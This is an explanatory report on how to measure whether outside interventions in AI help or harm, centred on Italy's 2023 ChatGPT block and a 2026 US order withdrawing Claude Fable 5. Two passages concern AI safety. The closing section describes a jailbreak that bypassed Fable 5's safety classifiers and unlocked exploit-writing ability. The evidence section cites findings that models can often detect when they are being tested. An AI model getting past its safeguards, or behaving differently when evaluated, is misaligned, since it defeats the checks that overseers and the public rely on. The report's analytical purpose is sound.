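# When outside interventions in AI development and deployment help or harm: the evidence

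## What it means for an intervention to help, and how that can be measured

Companies make most of the decisions about their AI systems, including when to train, release and retire them, but outside parties sometimes make these decisions. An external intervention is an action by a party other than the developer that stops, limits or sets conditions on building or offering an AI system. That party may be a government, a regulator, a court, or a supplier acting under orders, such as a chipmaker barred from shipping to certain customers. Since 2023, interventions have affected some of the most widely used AI products and some frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Supporters of each intervention point to the harm it averted, and opponents point to its downsides. Both claims are hard to check because they depend on what would have happened without the intervention,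 which nobody can observe.

Interventions take five main forms. A block stops people in one territory from using a system that stays available elsewhere, as when Italy blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023. A forced withdrawal makes a developer take a released system offline, as a US order did with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in 2026. A restriction on inputs limits what developers can buy, especially the advanced chips that supply compute, the processing power for training and running models. A condition on release allows a product's release if the developer meets a requirement, such as a safety test or an age check. A mandated pause would temporarily stop the training of new frontier models, but it has only been proposed so far.

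When a company chooses to halt its own training, the halt does not meet the definition of an outside intervention. A product change that a company makes because it expects a regulator's order is harder to classify, and an estimate of what the regulator achieved can depend on whether it includes that change.

The form of an intervention also affects how much we can learn about its effects. When one country blocks a product, researchers can compare it with neighbouring countries. A worldwide withdrawal leaves no country for comparison, and a pause that bound every frontier developer would leave no unaffected frontier developer. The effects of limits on chips appear slowly, because buyers can use their existing stocks for a while. A condition on release changes the product before the public sees it, so nobody can study the version that would otherwise have been released.

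### The effect and its missing half

Statisticians define an effect in terms of potential outcomes. For any outcome, such as the number of frauds in a country in May, Y(1) is its value if the intervention happens and Y(0) is its value if it does not. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0). After an intervention, Y(0) is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without it.

Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. A country that blocked a chatbot in April cannot also have left it running that month. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022), a survey of statistical methods, uses the standard name for this obstacle, the fundamental problem of causal inference. More data do not solve it, since even a perfect record of the country that imposed the block contains no observation of Y(0). Every estimate has to substitute something for the missing number, and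 most arguments over whether an intervention worked are about whether that substitute is sound.

An action can have a large effect and still do more harm than good. The UK government's evaluation guidance, the *Magenta Book*, therefore separates impact evaluation, which establishes what changed and how much of the change the policy caused, from value-for-money evaluation, which compares benefits with costs. Net benefit here means harm prevented and gains produced, minus costs and new harms, all measured against the same counterfactual. It is easy to break that last condition. For example, a critic who counts every hour users spent without a blocked chatbot as a cost, although many of them spent it with a rival product, has measured the costs against a world without rivals.

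### Choices that fix the answer in advance

Whether an intervention appears to help depends largely on choices the analyst makes before looking at any data, starting with which outcomes to measure. Blocking an AI service might reduce privacy breaches, slow down programmers and leave fraud unchanged. An analyst who measures only the outcome named in the regulator's order tests whether the block achieved the regulator's aim, and misses its other effects. The UK Cabinet Office, in its evaluation strategy for 2026 to 2030, says impact evaluations should cover unintended as well as intended outcomes, and examine how effects vary between groups, sectors, places and times.

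Whose welfare counts in an assessment depends partly on how the results are averaged. The interactive lesson *DiD for Regional Data* illustrates this by estimating whether expanding Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, reduced deaths among adults. Averaged over counties, the expansion changed the death rate by +0.12 per 100,000, which is practically nothing. Averaged over adults, the same data and method give a change of −2.56. Neither figure is a mistake, since one measures the effect on a typical county and the other the effect on a typical person. The lesson reworks an example from *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2025), in which Baker, Callaway and colleagues point out that California made up 4.5 per cent of the states that expanded Medicaid in 2014 but had 23.1 per cent of their adults. Similarly, if an assessment of a European AI rule counts each member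 state once, Malta has the same weight as Germany. A government may also leave foreigners out of the calculation altogether, which matters a great deal when most of the people who lose access to a system live abroad.

The period over which an intervention is assessed matters because costs and benefits seldom arrive together. Economists discount later benefits, counting them for less the further off they are. Averting $100 million of harm in twenty years is worth about $67 million today at a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, but only about $26 million at 7 per cent. Official rules for weighing costs and benefits are also unsettled. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that the US Office of Management and Budget updated its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis in 2023, then rescinded the update and reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025.

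The last choice is what to compare the intervention with, and it can change whether the intervention counts as helpful. Suppose a block prevents $10 million of fraud and costs users and firms $6 million. Compared with doing nothing, it has a net benefit of $4 million. But suppose a narrower order, which only required the developer to verify new accounts, would have prevented $8 million of fraud at a cost of $1 million. That order would have had a net benefit of $7 million, so the block is $3 million worse. A later order is a third alternative, and often the realistic one, since a regulator who holds back this month can still act next month with more information. Defenders of an intervention tend to compare it with doing nothing, while critics tend to compare it with the best order anyone can imagine, so they can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it helped.

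### Three ways to estimate the missing number

Difference-in-differences uses the change in an unaffected group to estimate the change the affected group would have seen without the intervention. Baker and colleagues call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences, and the earliest uses they know of date from the 1840s. In an invented example, country A blocks a chatbot on 1 April because fraudsters use it to write convincing messages, while neighbouring country B leaves it running. Fraud reports per 100,000 adults were as follows:

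| | March | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (blocks) | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Country B (does not) | 30 | 42 | +12 |

Difference-in-differences estimates the block's effect by subtracting B's change in fraud reports from A's, which gives 6 − 12 = −6. If A had followed B's path, its reports would have risen from 40 to 52 per 100,000 adults, but they rose only to 46. The block therefore prevented an estimated 6 reports per 100,000 adults. A before-and-after comparison in A would misleadingly make the block look useless, because reports rose by 6 at a time when fraud was rising across the region. Comparing the two countries in May would make it look harmful, because A had 4 more reports than B, but A also had more to begin with.

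All of this depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the block, the average change in A would have equalled the average change in B. In symbols, with 1 for March and 2 for May, the average of Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) must be the same in both groups. The levels of fraud in the two countries can differ by any amount. The estimate also depends on whether the changes are assumed equal in number or in percentage. If fraud would have grown by the same percentage in both countries, rather than by the same number, A would have reached 56 without the block and the effect is −10.

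Analysts usually defend the assumption by showing that the two groups moved together beforehand, but this is weaker support than it looks. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) calls the assumption untestable, because it concerns what the treated group would have done afterwards without treatment. Roth and colleagues add that tests of earlier trends often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence, and that going ahead only when the test finds no divergence can distort the result further. In one application in *Selection and parallel trends* (2022), where an experiment supplied a benchmark, difference-in-differences was biased even though the groups passed the test of earlier trends. Roth and colleagues describe a more candid practice, in which analysts assume that the trends diverge no more after the event than they ever did before it, and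 report a range. If the changes in A and B had differed by up to 4 in earlier two-month stretches, the effect of the block would lie between −10 and −2.

If neither B nor any other single country is a good match for A, synthetic control compares A with a blend of countries instead. The analyst looks for non-negative weights, adding up to one, at which a weighted average of untouched countries reproduces A's record before the block. The blend might be 50 per cent B, 30 per cent C and 20 per cent D. After the block, the same blend supplies the missing Y(0), and the gap between A and the blend is the estimated effect. The method suits a case with a single treated place, but it works best with a long earlier record, because its error shrinks as the number of earlier periods grows relative to the random noise in each. Usage figures for a new product start at its launch, and ChatGPT had been public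 for about four months when Italy acted. The method also leaves more to the analyst's discretion than its popularity suggests. In *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026) ran simulations modelled on data from Alaska, where the state has paid residents a dividend since 1982, and found that choices that look trivial can shift the results. In one example, changing which of three categories the analyst leaves out as the reference group moves the weight on a separate predictor anywhere from 25 to 46 per cent. They also found that a closer match before the event does not reliably show which version of the analysis to believe.

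An event study measures how an outcome, usually a share price, moves around the date of an announcement. The analyst first works out from ordinary days how a company's shares move with the market, then treats any departure from that pattern on the day as the effect of the news. Suppose a chipmaker's shares normally move 1.5 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the market. On the day of an export ban the market falls 1 per cent and the shares fall 6 per cent. The market accounts for 1.5 points of the fall and the ban for the other 4.5, which for a company worth $1 trillion is $45 billion. The speed of this method is its great attraction, but the figure is narrow. It is the change in what investors expect the company to earn, and it contains nothing for harm prevented to people who own no shares. It comes out too small if investors saw the ban coming, and it is worthless if the company published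 bad results the same morning. A privately held developer has no share price at all, so analysts have to make do with its listed suppliers and rivals. (In writing on difference-in-differences, "event study" also means a chart of the estimated effect in each period before and after a policy.)

### Where the comparisons go wrong

Regulators act after a scandal or a spike, and spikes tend to fade by themselves. Suppose country A normally had 34 fraud reports and the 40 in March were a chance spike. Without the block, the count would have fallen by 6 as the spike faded and risen by 12 with the regional trend, ending at 46. That is the figure in the table, so the block's whole apparent benefit would come from the spike fading. If a problem is accelerating when the regulator steps in, the error is reversed and a useful order looks like a failure.

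Firms can anticipate an order and change their behaviour before it takes effect. If the developer had seen a draft of A's order in March and immediately tightened its filters, saving 3 reports that month, then without any regulator there would have been 43 reports in March and 55 in May. The true effect is −9, but the comparison gives only −6. Baker and colleagues address this by dating the treatment from the announcement when the announcement already changes behaviour. That works for a law with a publication date, but less well when pressure builds over months of letters, hearings and leaks.

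An intervention can also affect the comparison group, which economists call spillover. Suppose fraudsters shut out of A turned to victims in B, and they account for 3 of B's 42 reports. Without them, B's reports would have risen by 9, so A would have reached 49 without the block, and the block prevented 3 reports per 100,000 rather than 6. If the two countries have equal populations, the block prevented nothing overall, because the fraud moved from A to B. The opposite error occurs when a developer responds to one country's order by changing its product for everybody. B then improves along with A, and the order's effect looks smaller than it was.

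When an AI system is restricted, some people switch to another that does the same thing. This substitution is part of the restriction's true effect, not a statistical error, but it misleads an analyst who measures only use of the restricted system. Visits to a blocked chatbot can fall to zero while fraud continues at the same rate because the fraudsters now use a competitor. Substitution also reduces the harm a restriction causes, since an office worker who switches to a rival product loses little. The net benefit depends on which users switch more readily. If determined criminals find another tool within the hour and ordinary users go without, the restriction loses most of its benefits while still doing most of its harm.

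Prevented harms leave no record. For frequent harms like fraud, a comparison group can still show whether an intervention reduced them, but this does not work for rare disasters. Suppose that an AI system creates a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophic attack, and that an order halves the chance. The probability of ten years without an attack is about 90 per cent without the order and about 95 per cent with it. A decade without an attack is therefore almost equally likely whether the order worked or not, so it provides little evidence either way.

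The harms of an intervention tend to appear within days, while the benefits tend to take years. A company can count the subscriptions cancelled in the week its model is blocked, but if the block encourages a habit of more careful testing, the resulting drop in accidents may take years to show. Early assessments therefore tend to capture more of the harms than the benefits. Some harms are also slow and invisible, though, such as the delay to a medicine that researchers would have found sooner with the blocked model.

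Often only one country or company receives the treatment. Roth and colleagues warn that the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty assume many treated and many untreated groups, and can perform poorly when few are treated. One remedy is to pretend that each untreated country imposed the block and see how large an "effect" appears by chance. If the block had no effect, the chance that A's gap would be the largest among 21 countries is 1 in 21, just under the conventional 5 per cent threshold. With only nine comparison countries, that chance can't fall below 1 in 10, however well the block worked. A temporary block is harder to assess because the standard versions of these methods assume that a treatment stays in place once it has begun.

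### What each kind of evidence can show

The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, a supplement to the Magenta Book, grades research designs by how well they let an analyst attribute a change to a policy, and places random allocation in the strongest category. Governments do not choose at random which country loses access to a chatbot, so the best available evidence on AI interventions usually comes from natural experiments, in which an event outside the researcher's control affects one group and not a similar one. A natural experiment can estimate the effect on one outcome, with a margin of error, in one place and over a period long enough to measure, but it cannot easily measure rare harms or outcomes that nobody recorded.

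Before-and-after counts show that something changed and when, but not why. They are better evidence of the cause when the change is large and sudden. If traffic to a website collapses within an hour of a block, no comparison group is needed to explain it, but a drift of a few per cent over half a year could have many causes.

Tests of whether other systems can do the same thing rank third, though they can settle one point. An evaluator gives the same tasks to the restricted system and to those still available. If an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, performs a dangerous task equally well, the order has not put that capability out of reach of anyone willing to download the model. This limits how much the order can have helped, but it doesn't show how many people switched. If every substitute fails, that doesn't show that anyone would have misused the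 original. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends a similar standard, called marginal risk, for judging danger in the first place. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people already face from older technologies such as search engines. The report also describes current techniques for evaluating models as nascent and ad hoc, and cites evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, which could lead evaluators to underestimate the harm.

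Models and simulations show what follows from a set of assumptions. Where the underlying science is mature, they can provide very strong evidence. Bommasani and colleagues remark that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. The science of how people misuse AI, or how fast rivals catch up after a restriction, is far less mature. A model of an AI intervention is more useful for finding which assumption the answer depends on than for the answer itself.

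Historical analogies can reveal mechanisms that a model's builder would have left out. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the tobacco industry, where companies suppressed independent research, and on seat belts and building codes, where they think regulation served both innovation and public trust. They add that no two cases of technological change are entirely parallel, and that they do not mean to equate AI companies with tobacco companies. An analogy can't show how large an effect would be in AI. It is also easy to pick one that supports a preferred conclusion, since the history of regulation contains many successes and failures.

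Forecasts and expert judgement rank last as evidence because they show what people believe rather than what happened. Forecasters with a long scored record deserve more weight, but nobody has such a record on the gravest risks from AI. Bommasani and colleagues found that experts interpreted the same partial evidence very differently, with some placing large-scale harm decades away and others within months.

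This ranking of evidence applies only to how much an action changed an outcome, and strong evidence is often easier to get for an action's costs than for its benefits. A natural experiment can measure lost revenue and lost working hours, but for an averted catastrophe there may be nothing better than a model and some forecasts. An assessor who accepts only the stronger kinds of evidence will conclude that almost any action against a rare disaster was a waste, while one who gives every kind equal weight will repeat whatever the forecasters already believed. Governments face the same difficulty before they act, since early measures may turn out to be unnecessary and waiting for proof may leave it too late to do anything. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, as quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, calls this the "evidence dilemma". One way to proceed is to work out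 how likely the harm would have to be for the action to be worth its cost.

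## Italy blocks ChatGPT, 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, issued an urgent order forbidding OpenAI to process the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT cannot answer users without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access in Italy on 31 March. It restored access on 28 April. The block was a good natural experiment because it began suddenly, had a definite end and did not affect similar neighbouring countries. At least four research teams have used it to estimate what people lose when a government blocks a chatbot.

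### The order, OpenAI's changes and the fine

The Garante had restricted the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023. It opened the ChatGPT case after press reports of a bug in the service on 20 March, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). It found no legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, for collecting personal data in bulk to train the model. It also objected that ChatGPT did not verify its users' ages, according to ITPro's *Italy’s ChatGPT ban branded an “overreaction” by experts*.

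OpenAI offered the Garante a meeting on 3 April, and its executives spoke to the regulators by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete before the authority would suspend its order. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, and show it to users before they signed up. It had to let people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT. If ChatGPT produced false information about someone, OpenAI had to let them have it corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased. OpenAI could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest", with an opt-out in the second case. It also had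 to ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18, though a child could pass this check by lying.

The other two measures had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a campaign in the Italian media by 15 May telling people it had probably collected their data, and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), a conference paper on the block, reports that access returned on 28 April, when OpenAI complied with the authority's demands.

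The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Its charges included failing to report the March 2023 breach, training on personal data without a legal basis, and never running an earlier information campaign due in May 2023. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate", according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, and challenged it in court.

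The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court in Rome that heard the challenge, ruled for OpenAI on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for cross-border data processing. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed over its unfinished case. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) pointed out, never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The reasoning also casts no doubt on the Garante's power to act in March 2023, almost a year before the Irish regulator took the lead.

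### Programmers without ChatGPT

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub timestamps every change to a public project, so researchers can follow output day by day in several countries.

On 20 April, while the block was still in force, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, which estimates the block's effect on developers' output. They used difference-in-differences to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France on the Monday and Tuesday before the block began and the Monday and Tuesday after. The abstract reports that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent for two business days and then recovered.

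That figure covers only releases, the packaged versions of a program that developers publish for others to download, and only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, and the block reduced that share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, or half. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so the estimated fall amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. Given the standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths. Three broader measures of activity showed no statistically significant change among the same users, and users without an organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

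A year later Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. They enlarged the sample to over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used four working days on each side of the block, stopping before Good Friday. They dropped releases as a separate main outcome and instead measured whether a user did any productive work on a given day, such as submitting or reviewing code, and how many of a user's proposed changes project owners accepted. They also divided users by account age rather than by whether users listed an organisation.

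Across all users, the second version found no clear effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer issues (entries on a project's list of bugs and requests). Without ChatGPT, users with accounts created in 2017 or later were about 2 percentage points more likely to do any productive work on a given day, from a base of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The effect peaked after two days and then shrank. Among users with older accounts, the chance of closing an issue on a given day fell by 0.8 points from a base of 2 per cent, though this is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

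Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation is that ChatGPT gave beginners bad code that they could not recognise as bad. They cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. They concede that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because GitHub does not record who was using ChatGPT before the block. The estimates therefore average over daily users and people who did not use it at all.

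Both versions used the same country, block and data source, so the reversal came from the choice of users, days and outcomes. In the first version, the fall in releases was clearest among users with older accounts and those with 15 followers or fewer, and the authors suggested that having few followers could be a sign of lower skill. In the second version, however, the less experienced users gained. The authors have withdrawn the 50 per cent figure in favour of a better result.

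*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer period. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it, and matched the Italians with similar developers in the other two countries. It measured productivity by adding up the projects each person started, the code changes they saved and the changes they proposed to others. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4 per cent during the block and returned to its earlier level afterwards. The recovery makes it more convincing that the block caused the fall, since an unrelated slump in Italy would have had to begin and end with the block to produce the same pattern.

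The decline was 15.2 per cent among the newest quarter of accounts, while more experienced developers showed no significant change. The newest developers had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. Bonabi and colleagues read this as lasting disruption, but one would also expect it if new Italian developers were falling behind for some other reason.

Two of the paper's other findings are weaker than they appear in the abstract. Use of programming languages new to the developer fell 8.4 per cent during the block, but this is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The abstract also attributes a 9.6 per cent increase in knowledge sharing (code reviews, issue reports and discussions) to ChatGPT. However, knowledge sharing did not fall significantly during the block, and it rose above its earlier level after access returned. Italians had access to ChatGPT both before and after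 the block, so access alone cannot explain the increase between those periods.

### Can the results be reconciled?

The two studies' results for developers as a whole can be reconciled. In the second version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that the block raised the chance of working on a given day by about 3 per cent, with a margin of error from −4 to +9. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that it reduced the amount of work by 6.4 per cent, with a margin of error from about 2 to 10. The two outcomes are not identical, but the ranges overlap, and both are far from a halving of output.

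The two studies found opposite effects for beginners. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other study's short window, arguing that software development cycles last longer than four days. Their own weekly figures count against this explanation. The largest weekly fall, 7.9 per cent, came in the first week of the block, 1 to 7 April, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

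Differences in how the studies define beginners may explain more of the disagreement. Kreitmeir and Raschky's "less experienced" group is about half of all users and includes accounts up to six years old, while Bonabi and colleagues' novices are the newest quarter. A beginner might also work on more days and still submit less code in total, although Kreitmeir and Raschky report a similar pattern when they count actions instead of active days. Neither explanation fully accounts for the disagreement. On the amount of work, the 16-week study deserves more weight because it also covers the return of access. But it did not measure code quality, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found their clearest gain among newer users in the acceptance of their work, so a beginner who submits fewer changes but has more of them accepted is not clearly worse off.

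### Getting around the block

Italians could bypass the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country, and programmers shared guides online. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky measured this by comparing Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. On an index from 0 to 1, Google searches about VPNs rose by 0.52 on the first working day of the block and by 0.21 on average over the week. Some Italians also used Tor, a network that conceals a user's location. The number connecting to it in the ordinary way did not change, but use of its "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by roughly a tenth.

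These figures show that people looked for ways around the block and that some found one, but not how many reached ChatGPT, because a search index measures relative interest and Tor has many other uses. Kreitmeir and Raschky first argued that developers lost output because they spent two days looking for ways around the block, but they could not link individuals' searches to their work. They later noted that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices, so people may have bypassed the block mostly on private computers.

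If some Italians kept using ChatGPT, the measured effect of the block understates the effect of losing access. Bonabi and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had a VPN, and found similar effects. This is a poor test, because the Google data show that interest in VPNs jumped on the first working day. VPN use also weakened the protection the order was meant to provide, since Italians who reached ChatGPT that way still sent personal data to OpenAI. A VPN could later let a child avoid the age gate too, because the Garante required it only for connections from Italy.

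Switching to another product was harder. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that two rival chatbots, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, remained accessible to Italians. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither was available in the three countries they studied, since Bard did not reach the EU until July 2023 and Claude did not reach Europe until May 2024. Their account is more credible because it gives dates. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes lines of code as a programmer types, stayed available. Productivity fell by 5.2 per cent on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 per cent on the others. Bonabi and colleagues treat those figures as similar and conclude that few people switched. That is reasonable given the margins of error, though some switching would also produce a smaller fall in the languages that Copilot fully supported.

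### Investors and financial analysts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues looked for effects in financial markets in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. Shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 per cent during the block, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The summary describes a comparison with matched European firms.

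Four weeks without a chatbot is unlikely to have made companies 8.7 per cent less valuable. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.5 per cent of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. Investors must have been reacting to something larger, perhaps the prospect of a long block or of stricter AI regulation in Italy, or else to unrelated news that affected the same companies that month. A fall caused by either of the first two would be a real consequence of the order, but it would reflect what investors feared, and access was back within the month.

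The findings on information are easier to accept. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian company, so trouble at the company cannot easily explain the gap. The drop in the number of forecasts does not show whether they became less accurate. The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, also reports that Italian analysts used AI less during the block, based on running their reports through software that detects AI-written text. Bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which traders offer to buy and to sell a share, widened as well, which makes trading more expensive and often means that traders are less sure what a share is worth. The spreads widened most for companies with few institutional or foreign investors and little analyst coverage, where losing an analyst's forecast would matter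 most.

### Longer bans at Stack Exchange

Italy's four-week block gave people little time to adapt. Bans on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, allow a longer comparison because they lasted up to about four months within the period studied. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and April 2023, 18 Stack Exchange communities banned AI-generated answers. The communities imposed these bans themselves, through volunteer moderators, so they were not outside interventions. The bans covered only posting AI text, and members could still use ChatGPT for anything else.

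*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 communities with a ban to 85 similar ones without. After a ban, members asked 13 per cent more questions. The number of answers per question did not change, but the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 16 per cent. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology, such as those on culture and the arts.

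The overall result is fragile. The bans began on different dates, which can bias the standard method, and an estimator designed for staggered dates found no significant effect for all communities combined. It did still find the effects outside science and technology. The communities also chose whether to ban AI, and those that did may have been changing in ways that matching on past activity does not capture.

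The effects of a ban varied with how reliable ChatGPT was in each community. Two people rated its answers to 1,612 of the communities' questions against answers that members had accepted. Where ChatGPT was less reliable, a ban increased the number of questions by about a quarter and did not slow answers. Where it was more reliable, a ban slowed answers and brought no clear increase in questions. This fits Kreitmeir and Raschky's suggestion that losing a tool can help people who were relying on its mistakes. The slower answers may not be purely a loss, because members asked longer and more subjective questions after the bans, and those take more effort to answer.

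Researchers at Stack Exchange could see a benefit of the bans because the same records showed both the benefit and the harm. The Italian order had a different purpose, and its benefits would not show up in GitHub data or share prices.

### The benefit nobody measured

The Garante acted to protect personal data, but none of these studies measured whether it succeeded. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) didn't either; it used the block to study how many reviews shoppers write. A study of the privacy benefit would need to measure how many people used the new tools to object, whether OpenAI corrected false statements about them, and how many children the age gate turned away. It would also need to estimate what OpenAI would have done without the order.

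The four-week block and the conditions for ending it probably had very different benefits. During the block, most Italians stopped sending new personal data to ChatGPT. But OpenAI had already trained its models, and people in other countries could still ask them about Italians. Most of any lasting benefit must therefore come from the conditions, which continued to apply after the service reopened. If OpenAI also offered the new tools outside Italy, a comparison between Italy and France would understate the benefit.

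The Garante could have demanded the same changes without blocking ChatGPT. If that would have worked as well, users lost access for no benefit. But OpenAI might not have complied as quickly. It asked for a meeting four days after the order and accepted most of the terms to get ChatGPT back online. The media campaign was due after access had returned, and the Garante later accused OpenAI of never running it. The fine came 19 months after the block and was overturned in court. This is only one case, and no court has ruled on the accusation about the campaign, but it suggests that the threat to keep ChatGPT offline achieved more than the slower procedure that led to the fine.

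WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), a university article on the share-price research, quotes Bertomeu's complaint that the regulator acted without a cost-benefit analysis or public consultation. The complaint may be fair, but his own data cover only the costs. A 6.4 per cent loss over four weeks is about one day's work. If, to use invented figures, 200,000 Italian developers each lost a day worth €250, the total would be €50 million, or about 85 cents for each of Italy's 59 million residents. The benefit would exceed this particular cost if the average resident valued the new rights at more than 85 cents. If OpenAI would have granted the same rights a month later anyway, residents would have to value a single month of them at more than that, which is a much harder test. GitHub data cannot show which comparison is right, or what anyone would pay. Some defenders of the order would reject weighing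 data protection against lost working days at all, because the GDPR treats it as a fundamental right.

The productivity estimates also date from the spring of 2023, when few people's work depended on ChatGPT and its code was often wrong. A more accurate model would weaken the case that beginners do better without it and make losing access more harmful. Ma and colleagues likewise expect that better reasoning could narrow the gap they found between technical and other subjects. But rival chatbots have since arrived in Europe, so blocking a single product disrupts users less because they can switch more easily. A block also protects them less, unless the rivals handle personal data better.

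## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Unlike Italy's block of ChatGPT, this withdrawal was worldwide, so people debating whether it helped have relied on weaker evidence, from tests of whether other models could do what officials feared Fable 5 would do.

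### Eighteen days offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In April, Anthropic had shared a first version of Mythos with a small group of companies because it considered the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous for general release. Through this programme, Project Glasswing, the companies used Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them. About 200 firms had access by early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Requests they blocked went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

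Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way to make a model do something its safeguards should prevent. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Fortune's reconstruction of the episode. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

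Accounts of what happened on 12 June disagree. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. According to the Miami Herald, David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that Amodei refused. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

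Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

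### The government's reasons and its terms

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his 12 June letter that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why he thought so. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing the laws that allowed them. He required a licence for any export or "deemed export", which in US law means giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

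Officials said in conversation that the jailbreak was their reason. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises public reports that the concern was that the jailbreak unlocked the model's full ability to find previously unknown flaws and write working code to exploit them. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose a national security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

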